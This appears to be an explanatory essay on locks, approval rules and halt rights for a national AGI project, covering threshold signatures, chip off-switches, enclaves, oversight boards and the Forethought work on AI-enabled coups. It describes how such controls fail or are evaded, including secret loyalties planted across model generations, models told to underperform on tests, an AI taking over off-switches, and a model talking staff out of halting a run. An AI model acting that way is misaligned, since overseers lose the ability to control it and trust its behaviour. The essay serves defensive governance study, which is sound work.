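and gives each holder one point on it. For *x* = 1 to 5, the values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can work out the curve and so recover the 7. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders could draw a curve through their points to fit almost any secret. (Real keys are enormous numbers, and real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing at all.)

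Whoever controls the machine that puts the key back together could copy it while it is whole. For approvals, the holders can avoid this by signing separately. The chips then check for three valid signatures, and nobody ever has the whole key.

Suppose a national AGI project requires three of five key holders to approve the training of its next model. The research team sends them the code, the data and the amount of computing it wants. Software reduces this package to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Three holders examine the package and sign the fingerprint, the chips check the signatures, and the run begins. If an engineer changes the training goals after the holders sign, the fingerprint no longer matches and the chips don't start the run.

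Suppose a fire destroys one holder's key. Any three of the other four holders can still approve a run, though they should replace the missing key soon. If the fire destroyed three keys, the two remaining holders could approve nothing. This might only delay a training run while engineers installed new keys. But if the keys protected the only copies of the encrypted weights, the project would lose its model for good.

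A foreign agent who captured one holder would still need two more to approve a run, and the other four could carry on without the captive. In general, with *n* holders and a threshold of *k*, an attacker must control *k* of them to misuse the system and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it:

| Rule | Holders needed to misuse it | Holders needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
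| All five | 5 | 1 |

Sastry and colleagues describe a rule in which all parties must sign. This gives the best protection against misuse, but one hostile or missing key holder could stop every run. They recognise that it would give great power to everyone with a veto. As with missile crews, requiring several signatures also adds little protection if three of the holders obey the same person.

The holders also need to know what they are approving, but a full description of a training run might contain secrets worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim about a run without revealing its details.

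### How a chip could check for approval

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a lock built into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition.

1. When the chip needs permission, each block generates a random number. The chip's owner sends these numbers to whoever can authorise its use.
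2. The authoriser signs a licence for each number. A licence for an old number doesn't work, so nobody can use one twice.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

A block stores only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so a thief who took the chip apart would find no secret. He would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To protect the authoriser's key, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. A three-of-five rule would be one way to do this.

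This lock controls whether a chip runs but has no effect on what it runs. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or approved workloads to future work.

Confidential computing runs a program inside a sealed area of a processor, called an enclave, which hides the program and its data even from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the version on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses identifying keys into the chip during manufacture. The chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature and can then produce a report for another processor to verify. A custodian could therefore keep an AGI's weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to an enclave whose report matched the approved software.

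Enclaves have a mixed record. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an enclave for ordinary processors, for instance by observing its physical side effects or inducing faults. Ansari also cites older research reporting that enclaves on AI chips covered only one chip at a time, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia had said it would extend them to cover multiple chips, so this limit may not apply to newer ones.

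### What a state could lock now

The four things a state might most want to lock are at very different stages.

| Target | What the holders would approve | What is possible now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The code, data and amount of computing | The data centre's owner can withhold machines; no chip yet enforces approval by several parties | The team could train elsewhere |
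| The weights | Access to the files or their decryption key | Companies already require two people | One successful copy is permanent |
| A dangerous capability | Use of a guardrail-free model | A separate lock on that model's files | More training could remove another copy's refusals |
| A single task | Each request | Human approval of rare, important tasks | A user can split a project into harmless-looking parts |

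Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. Requiring several parties to approve a training run is in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Nobody has settled how long to wait for a party that doesn't answer, or how much the checks would slow things down. Off-switches inside chips need more research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then four more years for them to become common. If a programme started in January 2027, they would become common in mid-2032 at the earliest.

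*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such locks into a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, but also acknowledges that some of the hardware isn't ready. Much of this research, however, is about enforcing rules on companies or foreign states that might cheat. A national AGI project would have an easier task, at least at first, because the state could control the data centres and put the lock in their software.

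OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a working system that tracks research jobs that use the company's models and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that needs to stop, and the software checks the job's permission at its next request for model output and rejects the request. The delay arises because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage. OpenAI controls all of this itself, but in principle the same check could look for three signatures. Such systems also need testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September 2026 and a run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

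Companies have gone further in protecting weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access must give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access expires. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists this two-person approval among more than 100 security controls.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy out a one-terabyte weights file, which would give guards a fair chance to notice.

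These measures are good evidence that two-person approval is practical, but Anthropic designed them mainly to stop attackers other than states. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* adds that the company's definition of "insiders" seems to leave out employees of the cloud providers whose machines process the weights. A national project that rented its data centres would have the same gap.

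### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, would do little to create locks of this kind. It is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version would give the government a year to require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone had diverted them (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Periodic inspections could be enough to meet that requirement.

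Another option is for the chip to answer a signal from a known location. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

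Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop anyone from using it. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) recommended that chips for the most dangerous models need regular licences and shut down outside approved areas. The bill moves away from that idea with a clause, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill covers exported chips, so it wouldn't affect a national project's data centres inside the United States. In mid-November 2026 legislators were still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act.

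Some opponents object to building any such mechanism into chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government backdoor that the Clinton administration promoted. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it. This precedent is a stronger argument against a remote off-switch than against a location check, because an attacker who took over the off-switch could stop the chip.

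### Why the lock is weaker than a PAL

Tampering with a modern warhead may ruin it. Designers have proposed AI chips that would disable themselves in a similar way, by blowing tiny fuses when someone breaks into them. But a thief who had already copied the weights would lose only the chip, and could run the model on another one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips without these controls will stay in use for years, even if every new chip has them. Encryption protects stolen weights as long as the thief lacks the key, but the weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine when the model runs.

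Ansari argues that designers should aim for locks that reveal tampering, since no lock can withstand a state with unlimited time. This standard makes sense for treaty monitoring, where inspectors can respond to a broken seal. It is much less useful for protecting model weights, because a copy may already be in another country by the time anyone notices the tampering.

Authorised access is also harder to limit. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes licences that name a model, a computing budget and a period of use, which the chip then enforces. The chip can measure how much computing someone has used, but people or systems outside the chip must judge whether the use did any harm. Suppose three holders approve an eight-hour safety test of a model without guardrails. The tester finishes in seven hours and spends the last hour asking the model for help with a cyberattack. The model, the budget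 and the hours all match the licence, so the chip allows it. A PAL has a similar weakness once a crew has entered the code, but the crew can only detonate the bomb.

A second approver watching the session or software checking each request might catch this, although the software would then need as much protection as the weights.

Whoever maintains a lock may be able to change it. Sastry and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a regulator would renew the licences while the chip's maker administered them and sent out new rules as firmware updates. The maker's engineers could then undo the regulator's decision. Petrie proposes preventing some tampering by building the public key permanently into the circuit. But if someone stole the matching private key, nobody could replace the public key in the chips already in use. To partly address this, Petrie suggests giving different batches of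 chips different keys.

A lock in software is easier to repair than one in hardware, but also easier to corrupt. The people who can update the data centre's scheduling system could remove the signature check, perhaps while appearing to fix something else. If the AGI wrote the project's code, it might be maintaining its own lock. As with the Minuteman launch codes, the official in charge may not find out. The holders would therefore need independent engineers to inspect the software that actually runs. For chips, Petrie suggests taking a sample apart and photographing the circuits.

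### When the lock stops a system the state needs

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, OpenAI's research models stop producing output. Engineers call this failing closed. A research laboratory usually just loses some work when this happens. But if an AGI were defending a country's power grid, an enemy could stop the AGI by crashing the permission system.

Petrie's off-switch fails closed, meaning that the chips stop by themselves when their permission runs out. They have to work this way because a thief could put stolen chips in a shielded room with no internet connection, where no signal to switch off would reach them. The same design makes a national AGI vulnerable to decapitation. If an enemy killed the authorisers, or cut the lines to them, the AGI would stop when its permission ran out.

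Petrie's remedy is to issue licences that last for days and to have other ways of delivering them, such as satellite links or couriers. The always/never dilemma then becomes largely a choice of how long licences should last, because a longer licence gives more time both to a state that has lost contact with the authorisers and to rebels who have seized a running data centre. If licences lasted three days and the chips renewed them daily, the state would have at least two days to restore contact, and the rebels would have up to three days to use the AGI.

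A power cut would be more damaging. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a short blackout could erase three days of permission. Nobody could store spare licences in advance, because each one has to match a random number that the chip hasn't yet generated. Backup power would make such a failure less likely.

Petrie also sketches a block that uses a counter instead of random numbers. If the chips had only this kind of block, officials could apparently sign future licences in advance and keep them in a safe at the data centre. That would be a form of pre-delegation, and whoever opened the safe could run the AGI without asking anyone.

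A design flaw in the blocks might also stop legitimate work. If every authorising key were destroyed, the chips would be disabled permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Sastry and colleagues warn that hostile people, or an AI acting against its operators, might take over a remote off-switch and use it to disable computers that others depend on.

An off-switch can slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is often too drastic, because it disrupts other work, and proposes slowing the chip by degrees. Ansari describes a similar design from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would still do the work of 1,000 at full speed. That might be enough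 to keep essential defences running but far too little to train a successor.

A state could set the locks differently for different work. Training runs and the use of models without guardrails can be delayed, so their locks can safely fail closed. A narrow model that defends the state's own networks should keep running when it loses contact. Its permission should last for weeks, and it should have no access to the more capable model's weights. The hardest case is an offensive operation during a war. A lock that failed closed could disarm the state, while one that failed open could let an attack go ahead after the people who approved it had changed their minds.

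## Who must approve an order to an AGI, and who may stop it?

A lock can enforce an approval rule, but someone still has to decide whose approval counts. Nuclear procedure requires a second person to be present whenever someone could misuse a weapon, and this helps only because the second person might refuse to go along. If an AGI does most of a state's work, another copy of the same model may fill that second role, and it may be unlikely to refuse an order that the first copy accepted.

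### Staff who would not refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three dangers.

The first danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A leader with loyal robot soldiers wouldn't have to persuade anyone. This could happen without a plot. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but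 nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

The second danger is that the head of an AI company could order the AI systems doing its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could then do the same to its successor. By the time an army tested a model before buying it, the loyalty might be several generations old. In 2025 the three researchers thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because it took a lot of skilled work by people who might reveal it. Automated research would remove the need for those people.

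The third is exclusive access. A president or chief executive could reserve the best model for a few people, perhaps citing national security or productivity to demand unmonitored use. The same leader could also tell the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that power could build up undetected inside companies, which they expect to use their most advanced systems in-house first and sometimes only there.

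Some arithmetic shows what a state loses when AI replaces its officials. Suppose an illegal order needs the work of twenty people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty comply is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). Now replace them with twenty copies of a model that has a 10 per cent chance of refusing this kind of order. The copies will probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all of them comply is close to 90 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and a real leader could replace an official who refused.)

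No regulation describes those twenty officials as a safeguard. They act as one only because the state needs their work. Once AI does that work, the safeguard disappears without any change in the law.

### Approvals, records and shared access

Forethought's researchers describe two ways to keep one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. An army could put each small group of weapons under a different officer, so that a general would need the cooperation of many officers to use a large number of them. Or a large force could act as one unit, but only on orders that several senior people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. Under the first option, officers throughout the ranks could still refuse an order, though they would all answer to the same commander, as missile crews do. The second can include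 people from outside the chain of command, but the check depends entirely on a few people at the top.

For models without guardrails, Forethought suggests requiring permission from several parties, or allowing access only through an interface that records what users do. These controls have to work against the project's most senior people, who could otherwise demand access. Guarding one model file isn't enough, because researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining could remove the guardrails. Forethought admits that it doesn't yet have a robust answer to this problem.

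An AGI would do so many tasks that people would have to review most of them afterwards, if at all. Forethought recommends keeping records and comparing them with each user's duties. Random checks of single requests would miss a good deal, because someone can split a project into parts that may each look harmless. If reviewers read one request in a hundred, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one part of a project split into a hundred requests, but they would have to read the user's other requests to find out what the project is. Hacking is especially hard to judge from one request, since an engineer who wants to fix a flaw also has to find it first.

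The last main remedy is to share access to the AI. If the president has an AI strategist, Forethought proposes giving the same level of access to other trusted people, including auditors and legislators from more than one party. An opposition lawyer could then use the model to look for weaknesses in an emergency decree that the president's copy had helped to write. But each new user of a dangerous model gives spies another target. Forethought would therefore give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and would have several government bodies oversee military abilities rather than share them widely.

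The three researchers acknowledge that strict rules could make a project much less productive, which would make the rules harder to introduce and easier for an ambitious leader to remove. They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because some people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, and partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone. The 2026 dispute over Claude tested the second reason. The Pentagon couldn't change Anthropic's terms by itself, but it could exclude the company and turn to suppliers that had raised no objections.

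A single national project would make most of this harder. No rival developer would be good enough to audit its models, and its own auditors might rely on AI with the same hidden loyalty they were looking for. One hidden loyalty or security flaw could also affect every system the government and army used. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless a country needs one to reduce other risks.

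### A board that approves and a technician who can stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project is wise, but proposes that Congress set up a civilian-led board of technical experts to make it safer. The project would have to obey the board's decisions, which would give the board more power than some of its precedents. Four physicists advised the committee that counselled the president on atomic energy in 1945, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect the Department of Energy's weapons plants and demand a reply to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer match because it makes binding rules for reactors.

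The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe, at four points:

- before the main training run
- after that run, and before the further training that refines the model
- before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computers

A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. Suppose the board copied the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members and no more than three from one party. If approval took four votes, no party could approve alone, and any two members could block approval. The members would also need protection from dismissal, or the president could replace the two who voted no.

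AI companies have begun to accept part of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as something to work towards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and release. A company that approves its own safety case has less reason to be strict than an outside board. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies at least set up a board to oversee in-house use and a separate team to enforce limits on who may use the strongest models.

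Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than those of 2025. If so, her rules would delay the project, and she thinks it should accept the delay. A government that believed a rival was close behind might lower the standard instead.

The board's role would also be limited once the AGI existed. It would decide whether a model was safe to train or to use for a certain kind of work, and leave strategy to others. If the president ordered the AGI to attack a rival's networks, the board might have nothing to vote on unless the attack required new access.

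Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any technician who thought a run was becoming dangerous could have it halted at once by telling a designated senior staff member. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of halting the run. The technician might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Unless someone below the board resolved the problem, the board would decide whether to resume the run. The president could also order a halt through the designated staff member.

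Hastings-Woodhouse takes this idea partly from Toyota, where any worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. In her version, the run would continue if the designated colleague were ill, asleep or working for someone else. It would be safer to have two such people on duty, either of whom could stop the run.

### Many to start, few to stop

Most uses of an AGI could follow the rule that starting something dangerous should require many people but stopping it only a few, because wrongly stopping it usually only causes a delay, while wrongly starting it may do permanent harm. The Minuteman missile system works partly this way. If a single crew sends a launch command, any other working launch control centre can cancel it.

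But a spy or an employee who opposed the whole project could abuse the right to stop. If 1,000 technicians each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of calling a needless halt each year, the project should expect about one a year. It would lose an hour if the halt expired quickly, but perhaps a week if everything had to wait for the board to meet. Requiring increasingly senior approval to extend a pause limits the lost time. A saboteur could still call a new halt every hour, so a second halt on the same evidence should probably need a second person.

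Hastings-Woodhouse considers a stricter version, in which technicians could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to answer quickly. This might be too slow if a model could become dangerous suddenly, and researchers disagree about how suddenly that could happen. She calls an immediate halt the most cautious policy.

Deciding who may stop an AGI is harder in wartime. Pausing a training run for an hour does little harm, but pausing the AI that protects the power grid could cause the blackout the enemy wants. If any technician could pause it, the enemy would need to bribe only one. Stopping a defensive system should therefore take at least two people, and they should be able to stop one task without stopping the rest. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the model behaving well. That switch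 would also need protection against misuse by a single person.

Halting the AGI can also be an abuse of power. If Congress and the courts used it to check the executive branch's claims, a president could gain a good deal by cutting off their access. The president should have the right to halt the training of new models and the executive branch's use of the AGI, but not its use by Congress or the courts.

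Some members of Congress want a legal way to stop dangerous AI, and by August 2026 they were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A project's leaders would find it harder to intimidate an outside official than one of their own technicians, but the official would probably hear about a problem later.

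OpenAI's Control Room shows that a run can be halted in 35 seconds, but that time starts only once someone has decided to act. If three managers need an hour to agree that something is wrong, a faster switch saves very little time. That delay is a good reason to let a technician stop the run first and explain afterwards.

### Could the model be the second person?

An AGI might itself refuse illegal orders. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that advanced AI agents should have a general duty to obey the law and refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would serve the person they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the reasoning. The law has long assumed that human agents, such as employees, must obey it whatever their employer wants. Otherwise an employer could profit from a crime by having someone else commit it. A leader who replaced human staff with AI that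 had no such duty would gain this advantage.

A law-following AGI could check whether every task is legal, including the millions that no person would review, and it would have no career to lose by refusing. But developers may not build one unless required to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society has not done so.

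The law may be least clear when the check matters most. In a constitutional crisis, the president, Congress and the courts may each claim to have the law on their side. Forethought considers three ways for a model to interpret a disputed rule and sees a danger in each. If the model tries to work out what the people who wrote the rule meant, their private intentions would count, which gives them too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole that nobody anticipated. Forethought recommends testing models in advance on a huge number of strange and controversial cases. This should prevent some surprises, but it can't settle who is right when a president defies a court.

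The law may also permit too much. Governments have many powers that they seldom use in full because they lack the staff. A tax audit of one opposition donor may be legal. An AGI could audit all 50,000 and find real mistakes in thousands of returns, and each audit might look lawful on its own. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the general problem that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. It adds that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to a model.

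Copies of one model will tend to believe the same false stories, whereas a second person may see through a story that fooled the first. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade their AI systems to support a coup. A leader with a private copy of the model could try hundreds of versions of an order until one worked, then send that version to every official copy, which nobody can do with human officers. A second model from a different developer would help, although it might have learned from much of the same text and so make some of the same mistakes.

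A leader might also have someone retrain the model to be more obedient. To make this easier to detect, Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing it in several secure places. The fingerprint would not help if the model had a hidden loyalty from the start.

A state could limit these problems by letting the model block an order it judged illegal until a court had reviewed it, but never letting the model's agreement replace a human approver's. If a false story fooled every copy of the model, the order would still need human approval, though the approvers might be less careful if they assumed the model had already checked it. If the model refused a lawful order by mistake, the state would have to wait for a court. That delay would be acceptable for most tasks but possibly not for repelling an attack.

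### Standing permissions and lost directors

A standing permission for cyber defence could let the AGI, or a narrower model, block hostile traffic, disconnect an infected machine, repair flaws and restore data from backups. All of this happens on the state's own systems, and people can reverse most of it. The permission should not cover disabling the attacker's computers or searching private ones. The AGI should also not be able to give itself new access, a decision Hastings-Woodhouse would leave to the board.

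Even repairs need monitoring, because someone who uses the AGI to find a flaw could secretly exploit it instead of fixing it. For this reason, Forethought wants several parties to monitor defensive work. Permission for this work should also expire, perhaps every month, so that officials have to review it.

The number of votes needed to direct the AGI should stay the same even if an attack kills some of the people who direct it or cuts them off from it. Lowering the number would reward anyone who got rid of the others. Suppose a group of five directs the AGI and three must agree. A plotter with one ally has two votes, which is too few. If two of the other three died and the rule changed to a majority of survivors, those two votes would be enough. Each member should also have deputies from the same institution in other cities, so that if the member from Congress died, someone else from Congress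 would take the seat and the president would not inherit it.

Nuclear planners worried that after an attack two people might each believe they were president. If both gave orders to an AGI, it might have to choose between them, and a model that can choose who commands it has a great deal of power. People should settle the question instead, using a list that the law sets in advance. Until three valid members were in place, the AGI would continue its standing defensive tasks and start nothing new. A nuclear state might not be able to accept such a gap, because its enemies have to believe that it could retaliate, but most of an AGI's work could wait a few days.

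For particular tasks, the rules might look like this:

| Task | Approval needed to start | Who can stop it | If the approvers are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the state's own networks | Standing permission, renewed monthly | Any two duty officers | Continues until the permission expires |
| Attacking a rival's computers | President and approvers from two other institutions | Any approver | Does not start |
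| Using a guardrail-free model | People from at least two separate teams, for a fixed purpose and time | Any of those people | Stops |
| Training a successor | Supermajority of an independent board | Any technician, for the first hour | Pauses |

### An urgent order to attack

Suppose intelligence analysts warn that a rival will black out the capital in six hours, using computers in a foreign data centre. The AGI has a plan to disable those computers, and the president wants to carry it out.

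If the president can act alone, the operation could begin within minutes. Nobody has to ask whether the report is true.

If the defence secretary must also agree to the president's order, it might take ten minutes longer. The secretary could catch a forged order, a wrong target or a decision made in anger. But both would be relying on the same report, and the president could dismiss a secretary who refused.

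Now suppose the president needs the agreement of a judge on call and a congressional leader from another party, each with deputies. The judge would ask whether the target and the purpose were lawful. The congressional leader could test the evidence using separate analysts and separate access to the AGI. These checks might take two hours. The congressional leader might also leak the plan or block it for political reasons, and the judge might know little about military operations.

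To compare the three rules with invented numbers, suppose that five of 100 such warnings are false. The president alone would attack on all five. The secretary might spot one, leaving four mistaken attacks. The outside approvers, with their own analysts, might spot three, leaving two, but they might also take too long in three of the 95 genuine cases. Compared with the president alone, they would prevent three mistaken attacks but cause three late ones. That is worthwhile if a mistaken attack does more harm than a late one, which seems likely here because a mistaken attack could start a war, while the defensive systems would still be protecting the grid under their standing permission as the approvers deliberated.

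The difference is greater if the order is an abuse of power. Suppose the data centre actually hosts a newspaper run by exiled critics of the president, and the president has had the report written to justify the attack. The secretary may have been chosen for being unlikely to object, while the congressional leader has good reason to object. Forethought would go further and ban attacks on the state's own institutions or on the bodies that oversee the AGI.

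With only ten minutes' warning, the outside approvers probably couldn't answer in time. An emergency exception for the president would be dangerous, because the president would also decide what counted as an emergency. The outside approvers could instead examine the plan weeks earlier and approve it for certain targets, under certain conditions and for a limited time. The president and the defence secretary could then carry it out quickly, but would need fresh approval for anything else. Any approver could still halt the operation, though this would not repair the damage the AGI had already done.

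Someone would still have to decide within those ten minutes whether the conditions had been met. That is harder for a cyberattack than for the nuclear attack Eisenhower's commanders had to confirm. If officials couldn't tell in time, the advance approval would not apply, and the state would have to rely on its defences.
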